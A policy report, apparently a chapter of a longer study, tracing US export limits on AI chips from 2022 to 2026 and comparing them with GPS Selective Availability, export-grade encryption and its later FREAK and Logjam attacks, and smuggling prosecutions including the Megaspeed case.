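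Allen and Goldston (2025) recount in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that BIS later concluded the slower chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability". They also note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. R1's release in January 2025 was so unexpected that the Nasdaq share index fell 3.1 per cent in a day. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and rewrote its training software to get round the slow links.

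The mistake in the link limit let Chinese companies buy chips nearly as good as the best for almost 13 months, until the next revision took effect on 17 November 2023. When companies complained that the 2022 rule had come in too quickly, BIS replied that even a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### October 2023: density

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition and kept the 4,800 TPP threshold, so any data-centre chip at or above that threshold needed a licence. This change was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both exceed 4,800 TPP, although administration officials said that the new density limit would catch them, according to Export Compliance Daily.

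The density limit addressed another workaround, which the law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, describes as buying more, smaller chips. If Nvidia split the H100 design into four separate chips, each would have about 3,950 TPP, under the 4,800 limit, and the four together would do roughly the work of one H100. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule therefore covers any data-centre chip with at least 1,600 TPP and a density of 5.92 or more. To get below 1,600 TPP, Nvidia would have to split the H100 into at least ten chips, and the buyer would have to link them all together.

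The rule also set lower limits for weaker data-centre chips. These limits cover chips of 2,400 to 4,800 TPP with a density of at least 1.6, and chips of 1,600 TPP or more with a density of at least 3.2. A company that wanted to sell one of these chips to China could notify BIS 25 days in advance instead of applying for a licence, and could proceed if BIS did not object.

BIS also replaced the 2022 rule for scoring chips with the TPP formula, because companies had complained that it let them calculate a chip's score in several ways. It extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It would normally approve sales to most of these countries.

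Gaming cards were harder for BIS to regulate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in the same month as the first controls, scores about 5,300 TPP. BIS exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that the maker had not "designed or marketed" for data centres, and let companies sell faster gaming chips to China after giving notice. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower RTX 4090 for China that fell below 4,800. The exemption depends partly on how the maker describes the product, a weakness that officials had removed from the accelerometer entry by 2008.

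In a comment on the 2022 rule, one company warned that the upgrading problem of the 1990s would return, and that Chinese owners would quietly turn ordinary computers into supercomputers after delivery.

### Memory and the H20

Nvidia designed three data-centre chips for China under the 2023 rule, each just below a different threshold. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 at which density starts to matter. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.1, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20, the most powerful, has a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. It has about the same silicon area as the H100 but less than a sixth of its TPP, which brings its density down to 2.9.

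The H20 was a much better chip than its TPP suggested, because it also had full-speed links, which BIS no longer limited, and faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the chip normally has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token (a small piece of text) it produces. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with about 48 for an H100. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them and calculation becomes the bottleneck.

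TPP was a sensible measure for training, which was the use officials had in mind. BIS said in 2023 that it wanted to catch chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. During 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so running models took a growing share of computing. The unchanged TPP limit therefore missed more of what made a chip useful for AI.

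In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an AI chip's package, but it did not restrict the H20. A stack needs a licence if it can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. A typical stack of the kind in an H100 moves about 820 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. The control was meant to hold back Chinese companies that make their own AI chips and need foreign memory. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, it does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese companies could therefore still buy the H20 with its memory attached.

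In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. This closed the gap about 18 months after the density rule had opened it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement stopped the sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few did.

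### Country tiers and caps

These limits applied to each chip, so a buyer could still add computing power by purchasing more chips. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to limit the total. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could still expect to be refused. All other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland, faced a cap on the total computing power they could buy.

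The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the cap. Companies that met security standards could apply for a larger allowance, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country. The big American cloud companies could build abroad under a general approval, but had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

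Measuring total TPP was a good way to deal with clustering, which had defeated the limits on computers, because ten thousand slow chips use up the same share of a cap as two thousand faster ones with the same combined TPP. But officials now had to decide how much computing each friendly country should be allowed, and several of those countries objected, as did the chip industry.

Companies had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. No replacement came for 18 months. The abandoned rule remained in the regulations, and companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow, according to the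 law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors to decide whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. BIS formally withdrew most of the framework in November 2026, but the withdrawal rule also applies a threshold for total computing power, 12 million TPP or about 760 H100s, to remote use by Chinese companies.

Another measure from the same week in January 2025 has lasted longer. A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know how fast the finished product will be, so it can't easily apply the TPP limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is over the limit unless BIS trusts the designer or other evidence shows that the chip isn't. A count of fewer than 30 billion transistors is one form of evidence;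 the H100 has 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS scheduled this figure to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. This is a small example of the automatic increase that the National Academies proposed for computers in 1991.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, if the government received 25 per cent of the sales revenue. The H200 is an H100 with faster memory. Its total processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and more than six times that of the H20.

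BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It left the 2023 limits alone, so the H200 still needs a licence. What changed was how BIS treats the application. For chips below 21,000 TPP with a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with a decision case by case, provided that the seller accepted a long list of conditions:

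- The total sold to China, measured in TPP, could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to US customers of the same chip.
- Sales could not delay any US order or use up factory capacity that US customers needed.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer could not be a military user or let one use the chips remotely, and the seller had to hand over a list of remote users from China and seven other places.

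The volume limit allowed large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, China could have bought 500,000, with a combined 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times the three-year cap the abandoned framework set for India or Poland.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States, and BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan, where the factories are. Routing the chips through the United States let the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

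Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy by arguing that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market harmed the United States. Opponents wanted to keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the opponents some support. They found that Huawei's best chip was only a little weaker than the H200, but that in 2025 Huawei could make only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's volume, so H200s could add a great deal to Chinese companies' supply. But they doubt that export controls can keep any country behind for long.

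Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Washington had by then licensed a wider group of buyers (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The Chinese government was now holding up the trade too, by deciding on import licences one at a time. Reuters reported in August that the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China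 (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. The only deliveries with a public figure are the roughly 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received. They amount to about 320 million TPP, less than half the cap the 2025 framework would have set for a single middle-group country.

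### Compared with the computer limits

The limit on computers rose nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, but the 4,800 limit for AI chips has not changed since October 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubles about every 1.4 years. At that rate, the best chip becomes roughly seven times faster in four years, so a fixed limit gets stricter relative to the best chips available elsewhere.

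They also measured the gap between the best chip on sale in the United States in 2025, at about 56,000 TPP, and the best chip Nvidia could sell to China under each set of rules. Under the 2022 limits the gap would have been 3.5-fold, since the H800 would still have been legal. Under the later limits, with the H20 as the best legal chip, it was 23.6-fold. When Washington allowed the H200, the gap returned to 3.5-fold, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800. The H200 has better links and memory, so in January 2026 BIS was prepared to license a stronger chip than the one it had stopped Nvidia selling in 2023. By then, however, the H200 no longer matched the fastest American chips, as the H800 had in its day. The comparison uses only peak TPP, so it overstates how far behind the H20 is for running models.

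Officials justified loosening computer limits in the 1990s by arguing that the machines were too common to control. That argument did not apply to the H200, because the January 2026 rule required sellers to prove that exports would not leave American customers short, which only makes sense for a scarce product. The decision to allow H200 exports was a political choice about trade and industry, and the 25 per cent payment had no counterpart in the earlier computer controls.

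Officials also chose the numbers differently. The Stanford team that studied computer controls in 1995 tried to work out, however roughly, what speeds different military tasks needed. BIS has described the military uses of AI chips only in general terms, such as weapons design and surveillance, and its limits closely follow particular products. The 2022 limits of 4,800 and 600 fit the A100, as does the density limit of 5.92, against the A100's 6.0. The 2026 limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X, which are about 20,900 and 6,000. Limits of this kind are quick to write and easy for companies to apply, but chip designers can also see from them exactly how much performance to remove. The H20 came within 1.5 per cent of the limit it had to stay under.

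## Selling a weakened version: the civilian GPS signal and export-grade encryption

The A800 and the H20 were weaker versions of chips that Nvidia sold freely elsewhere. The US government made the same compromise twice in the 1990s. It broadcast a deliberately inaccurate GPS signal to civilians while its own forces used an accurate one, and it made encryption software easy to export only if the keys were short enough to break.

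Selling a weakened version appeals to officials because a ban sends customers to other suppliers. William Reinsch (2025), in *Export Controls: The Perennial Debate Continues*, recalls the late-1990s argument that if countries were determined to buy encryption, it was better for the American economy and security that they bought it from American companies. Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export control office at the time, thinks Washington's case for selling AI chips to the Gulf states closely resembles that argument. A weakened product lets officials accept the argument and still keep an advantage, as long as the buyer can't undo the weakening.

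### The deliberate error in GPS

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by 100 billionths of a second makes the distance wrong by about 30 metres.

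Selective Availability (SA) was an error that the military deliberately added to the civilian signal. The satellites' clocks ran slightly fast and slow in a pattern that outsiders could not predict ("dither"), and the satellites could also broadcast false data about their orbits ("epsilon"). Military receivers held a key that removed both errors. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the resulting accuracy as 100 metres for civilians and 21 metres for the military, 95 per cent of the time. Without SA, civilians could expect about 30 metres, and tests at the time had achieved 5 to 10 metres.

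Civilians could remove most of the error with a method called differential GPS, which needs one extra receiver at a precisely surveyed point. If the true distance from that point to a satellite is 21,000,000 metres and the receiver there measures 21,000,060, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 60 metres for that satellite. A ship 50 kilometres away that measures 21,014,360 metres to the same satellite applies the correction and gets 21,014,300. The clock error is identical for both receivers, so the correction cancels it even if nobody knows how the military generated it. The ship does this for every satellite in view and then calculates its position as usual.

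Errors from false orbit data cancel a little less well, because the satellite is at a slightly different angle from each receiver. If the broadcast orbit is wrong by 100 metres, the resulting errors at two receivers 50 kilometres apart differ by at most a quarter of a metre, since the satellite is some 20,000 kilometres away. The difference grows with the distance between receivers, so services that cover a whole continent use many stations and send separate corrections for each satellite's orbit.

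Corrections also go stale as the dither changes. Stations usually send both the error and the rate at which it is changing, so a correction loses accuracy only when that rate changes. The National Research Council reports an agreed limit on this acceleration of 8 millimetres per second squared, 95 per cent of the time. At that limit, by the formula ½*at*², a correction is 0.4 metres out after 10 seconds and 3.6 metres out after 30. It stays accurate to within 20 centimetres for about seven seconds. The council calculated that this would rise to 22 minutes with the dither off. The dither forced stations to transmit more often, but a modest radio link could keep up.

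The Defense Department was adding an error to the civilian GPS signal, but by 1995 companies were selling corrections accurate to about a metre in the United States and most other populated areas. The Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were also spending government money to remove the error. They were planning services that would together cover the entire country, because ships entering harbours and aircraft approaching runways needed accuracy better than 100 metres.

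The Defense Department gave the National Research Council two reasons for keeping the error in the civilian signal. Enemies were more likely to use the uncorrected signal, because using corrections took more effort and skill, and US forces could find and destroy a correction station or jam its broadcasts. The council accepted that enemies might not be using corrections yet, but thought that anyone able to operate GPS-guided weapons could set up a station. The equipment was small, took less than an hour to install and could transmit in short, low-power bursts that were hard to detect. The council also doubted that the difference between 30 and 100 metres mattered much in an attack on a city, where 100 metres was accurate enough for chemical or biological weapons.

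For ballistic missiles the gain was small too. A missile with a range of 600 kilometres is travelling at about 2,400 metres per second when its engine stops. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its range is *v*²/*g*, so an error of one metre per second in its speed moves the point of impact by 2*v*/*g*, or about 490 metres. A civilian receiver could measure speed to roughly 0.3 metres per second with the deliberate error on and 0.1 with it off, which correspond to misses of about 150 and 50 metres. If wind, re-entry and poor knowledge of the target add an independent 150 metres, the total miss is about 210 metres with the deliberate error on and 160 with it off. The deliberate error did more against a cruise missile with a small conventional warhead aimed at a single strong building, because it must land within a few metres.

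The US military also depended on the civilian signal. During the Gulf War and the occupation of Haiti, it reduced the error it added to that signal because too few of its troops had military receivers. Iraq could therefore have used a nearly undegraded signal in the one large war the United States fought in those years. Most military receivers also had to find the civilian signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one, so American forces could not simply jam the civilian signal in a war zone.

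The council recommended developing receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly, so that the military could jam the civilian signal where it was fighting without affecting users elsewhere. It wrote that relying on Selective Availability (SA) was "a strategy that will ultimately fail". It wanted this deliberate error turned off immediately, with the option to restore it kept for three years.

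Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) agreed in *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House, that corrections helped users get round selective availability (SA), the deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, by reducing the error from about 100 metres to 5 or 10 metres, or less. But they were more worried about who would control the corrections. They advised the United States not to broadcast corrections over wide areas, and to discourage others from doing so, until it had jamming equipment or diplomatic agreements to deal with misuse. They also estimated that civilian GPS sales were about three times military sales, and warned that foreign governments would build their own systems if they could not rely on this one.

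Under Congress's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, the Defense Department would lose the right to use SA after 1 May 1996 unless it produced a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces in other ways. In March 1996 President Clinton promised to end SA within ten years, with annual reviews. According to Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000), many observers guessed that this meant 2003 or 2004, and the May 2000 announcement that SA was ending surprised them.

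The error stopped a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Receivers around the world became more accurate within a minute or two, without modification. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a full day of readings from a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, before and after the change.

| Signal | Radius containing 95 per cent of positions |
|---|---|
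| Civilian, error on (official limit) | 100 metres |
| Civilian, error on (Erlanger, 1 May 2000) | 45.0 metres |
| Civilian, error off (Erlanger, 3 May 2000) | 6.3 metres |
| Military (official limit) | 21 metres |
| Civilian with Coast Guard corrections | 1 to 3 metres |

The Erlanger station had a surveying receiver that used two frequencies to cancel delays in the upper atmosphere, so a hiker's receiver was less accurate than 6.3 metres. The government's *Selective Availability* page told ordinary users to expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres or better. The Coast Guard figure is for the corrected signal, whose accuracy hardly changed when the deliberate error ended. Anyone with a correction service had been getting more accurate positions than the military's official limit all along.

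The military said it would develop ways to block GPS in a particular region. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add error to the civilian signal.

### Key lengths

The government degraded the GPS signal itself because it ran the service, but it made private companies weaken their own encryption products. Under a 1992 arrangement between the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs with secret keys of up to 40 bits. Longer keys needed a licence that took much longer to get, except for some uses such as banking. Netscape, the leading maker of web browsers, therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit one abroad.

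A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A machine that tries every 40-bit key in an hour needs about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. Volunteers and researchers showed how long such searches took in practice through a series of public challenges.

| Date | Key | Machines | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits, from Netscape's export browser | About 120 workstations and two parallel computers, used by Damien Doligez of the French institute INRIA | 8 days |
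| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations at Berkeley, used by the student Ian Goldberg | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers' computers over the internet, up to about 14,000 in a day | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One machine with about 1,800 custom chips, built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, for under $250,000 | 56 hours |

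These times depend partly on luck, because a search ends when it reaches the right key. Goldberg had tried about a third of the possible keys when he found his, and the 1998 machine had tried about a quarter. Search speed is a better measure. Goldberg's workstations tested about 100 billion keys an hour, so they would have needed about 82 years to try every 56-bit key. The 1998 machine tested about 90 billion a second, so it could try every 56-bit key in nine days and every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

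The searches used idle office computers and a budget a small company could afford, so they set an upper bound on the cost of an attack. An intelligence agency could surely attack for less. In January 1996 seven cryptographers and engineers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, advised businesses to use keys of at least 75 bits, or 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

A 40-bit limit let the NSA read foreign traffic, but it also let anyone with a few hundred computers do so. By contrast, only holders of the military key could remove the GPS error directly. The Clinton administration tried to get a similar exclusive advantage with encryption. From January 1997 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised that within two years they would build in "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain a user's key. Few customers wanted key recovery. At the end of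 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without the promise, a few months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

The United States then tried to have other countries adopt similar limits. According to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019), the Wassenaar countries agreed in 1998 to control encryption above a certain key length, leaving shorter keys uncontrolled at the request of the United States and its industry. But in January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a single technical review, and let them sell retail products to foreign governments as well. Exports to a few embargoed countries remained banned. Later that year the European Union abolished most controls on trade in encryption among its members, and the United States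 eased its own rules for those countries to match.

Ruohonen and Kimppa attribute part of this change to the key searches. Following Diffie and the cybersecurity policy expert Susan Landau, however, they give more weight to larger forces, such as the end of the Cold War and business demand for secure computing. Foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and American courts were hearing challenges to the rules on publishing code.

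### The weak ciphers after 2000

Companies had to build the weak ciphers into software that both Americans and foreigners used. A browser and a web server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher, under a protocol now called TLS. An American company that wanted foreign customers had to support the export ciphers on its server alongside the strong ones. The rules that required the weak ciphers ended in 2000, and a later version of TLS dropped them, but many companies never turned them off.

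In 2015 two groups of researchers found that this left even users of strong encryption exposed. In *A Messy State of the Union*, first presented that year, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) built a tool that sent TLS programs messages in the wrong order and flagged any program that did not reject them. They tested eight software libraries that browsers and servers rely on and found serious flaws in six.

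One flaw involved the public keys that a browser uses to encrypt the secret key it sends to a server. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which takes far less work than trying every possible key. The export rules had limited public keys to 512 bits. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999, and by 2015 it took hours.

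The attack, which the researchers called FREAK, needs someone who can intercept traffic between the browser and the server. The browser asks for full-strength encryption. The attacker changes the request to ask for the export version, and the server replies with a 512-bit key and a genuine signature. The attacker passes this to the browser, which should reject a message it never asked for but accepts the weak key because of the flaw. If the attacker has already factored that key, they can read and alter everything the browser sends. Attackers could easily factor the key in advance because many servers created one 512-bit key at startup and reused it for days.

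Internet-wide scans showed that more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted export keys. Among servers whose certificates browsers trusted, the University of Michigan found more than a third at risk. Vulnerable browsers included Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), the affected sites included those of the White House and the NSA. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer working with the team, factored servers' keys on rented Amazon computers. *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) puts the cost of cracking the NSA site's key at around $100.

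The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the design of TLS itself, so it worked even against browsers that followed the rules. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019; first version 2015) describes the attack. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the browser and server create a shared secret using a large public prime number. The server signs the prime, but the signature does not cover the choice of cipher. An attacker can therefore request the export version from the server and pass its 512-bit prime to the browser as part of an ordinary full-strength exchange.

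Breaking a Diffie-Hellman exchange takes two steps, and almost all the computation is in the first, which depends only on the prime. In March 2015 the researchers scanned 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4 per cent, about 45,000, accepted the export version. Of these, 92 per cent used one of two primes that were built into common server software. The researchers spent a week computing on each prime, using about 89,000 processor-core hours for one of them. They could then break any connection that used either prime in a median of 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

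Both papers measured how many connections an attacker could have broken, but not how many were actually broken. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK a poor tool for ordinary criminals, who can seldom control the network between a user and a website, but a good one for state agencies, which often can. DROWN, a third attack on leftover export ciphers, followed in March 2016. According to Heninger's lecture slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, 25 per cent of popular sites were vulnerable to it.

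### Repairing a weakened product

Weakening GPS and encryption also hurt American users. SA degraded the signal for American drivers and surveyors as much as for foreign armies, and the export ciphers left holes in American websites because American servers had to communicate with foreign browsers. A slow chip in a Chinese data centre does not weaken a fast one in Virginia, so sales of slow chips may not face this pressure, which was one of the main ones that ended the other two policies.

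The weakened GPS signal and export-grade encryption also differ in how a buyer can make up for the weakness. The GPS error amounted to one changing number per satellite. Once a single station had measured it, any number of users could subtract it with almost no extra effort.

Users of a 40-bit browser had no added error to subtract, because the weakness was how little work an attacker needed to break the encryption. A programmer could have compensated by encrypting each message three times with different keys, which raises the attacker's work from 2⁴⁰ steps to about 2⁸⁰. But the Commerce Department approved 40-bit software only if the program could not encrypt the same data more than once and users could not change how it worked. Ordinary users could only replace the weak cipher, and many did so with Fortify, a free Australian program that switched on the full-strength ciphers in Netscape's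 export browser.

Neither outside information nor a software patch can restore a chip's missing speed, but a buyer can add more chips. How many depends on what the maker took away. For the H800, which lost only link speed, an eighth more chips may be enough. For the H20, which lost most of its calculating speed, the buyer needs about 6.7 chips to match the peak speed of one H100.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws up to 7 megawatts, at 700 watts per chip. Matching its peak speed takes about 67,000 H20s, which draw up to 27 megawatts at 400 watts each. The extra 20 megawatts cost about $14 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips cost far more than the electricity. At rough market prices of $12,000 for an H20 and $27,000 for an H100, the H20 cluster costs about $800 million and the H100 cluster $270 million.

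Networking widens the gap between the H20 and the H100. Nvidia typically puts eight chips in a server and joins them with its fastest links, while the network between servers is roughly a ninth as fast for each chip. Matching the calculating speed of eight H100s in one server takes 53 H20s in seven servers, so results that would have stayed on the fast links must cross the slower network. The buyer also needs nearly seven times as many network ports and more switches and cables, and more parts can fail during a training run.

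These figures use peak calculating speed, which matters most for training. A buyer who wants to run finished models loses much less, and may lose nothing, because the H20 has faster memory.

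## Smuggling, resale and remote use

Making up for weaker chips is expensive, so a Chinese company that trains large models has a strong reason to get the banned ones. It can have someone buy them under another name. Unlike a buyer of gyroscopes, it can also rent remote access to them in a country where they are legal.

### Gyroscopes sent through friendly countries

Yao Yi, president of Lion Photonics in Beijing, wanted military fibre-optic gyroscopes from a company in Massachusetts, but the State Department refused him a licence. According to *Guilty Plea Ends China Export Attempt* (2001), Yi and Collin Xu then tried to buy them for Xu's company, Lion Photonics Canada, which would send them on to China. Xu pleaded guilty in November 2000 and received two and a half years in prison. Yi pleaded guilty three months later and faced up to ten years. The plan was crude, because the Canadian company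 shared its name with the Chinese one and the refused application had already given officials Yi's name. A buyer who had never applied for a licence and used an unrelated company would have been much harder to notice.

The second case involved false paperwork for an export to a friendly country's armed forces. In March 2018 First Call International, a Texas parts dealer, shipped five aircraft displays worth about $117,500 to a British firm, for the Turkish defence ministry. Each display contained a QRS-11, a small gyroscope that Boeing had already paid a penalty for exporting without a licence. According to BIS's *Settlement Agreement* with First Call, the company first declared that the displays needed no licence. Six months later it claimed a licence exception for trusted countries, which requires a signed statement from the foreign buyer before shipment. First Call had no such statement,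 so its president advised the British firm to write one and backdate it to 1 January 2018.

BIS learned of the problem because the displays' manufacturer reported that First Call had never sent it the statement. First Call also shipped F/A-18 fighter parts to Australia knowing they were for Malaysia's air force, which was not eligible for the exception. The company settled in 2024, six years after the first shipment. BIS set a penalty of $439,992 but required First Call to pay only $75,000, about half the value of the goods, because it could not afford more.

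In both cases the goods were to go first to a company in a country that raises few suspicions, and then to the real user. Customs officers see the box and the form for the first leg. They learn of the second leg only if someone along the route tells them or officials visit the buyer.

### The AI chip prosecutions

Smugglers of AI chips use the same methods, but the sums are much larger. The Departments of Commerce and Justice's *Joint Statement* (2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations since the Trump administration took office, involving chips worth billions of dollars. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the shell companies and false paperwork in four of the federal cases.

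In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending about 400 A100s to China through Malaysia. The buyer on paper was a Tampa estate agency that, according to prosecutors, sold no property. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand.

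The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that a Bangkok firm called OBON received at least $2.5 billion of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total, so anyone who compared the two could have seen that something was wrong. Prosecutors alleged that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find.

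Other governments have brought cases too. Singapore is prosecuting the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, who has pleaded not guilty. According to indictments in Taiwan, smugglers sent 64 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips through Japan. Morales (2026) reports in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* that the authorities stopped 56 of them because of problems with the documents, and eight got through. Morales counts 74 servers in all that reached China. With better forgeries, the smugglers might have got the whole shipment of 64 through.

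A front company can also have chips made to order instead of buying finished ones. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through such companies.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from legal rental. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was based in China. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

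The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue.

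Even an audit by the manufacturer has not settled whether any of Megaspeed's chips are missing. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, its customer, at the US government's request. Using Megaspeed's records, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

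The case also raises doubts about relying on sellers to check their customers. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. In November 2026 Nvidia opened an investigation into him after he admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of being a Chinese spy. He left the company and returned within two weeks. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them.

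### How many chips have reached China

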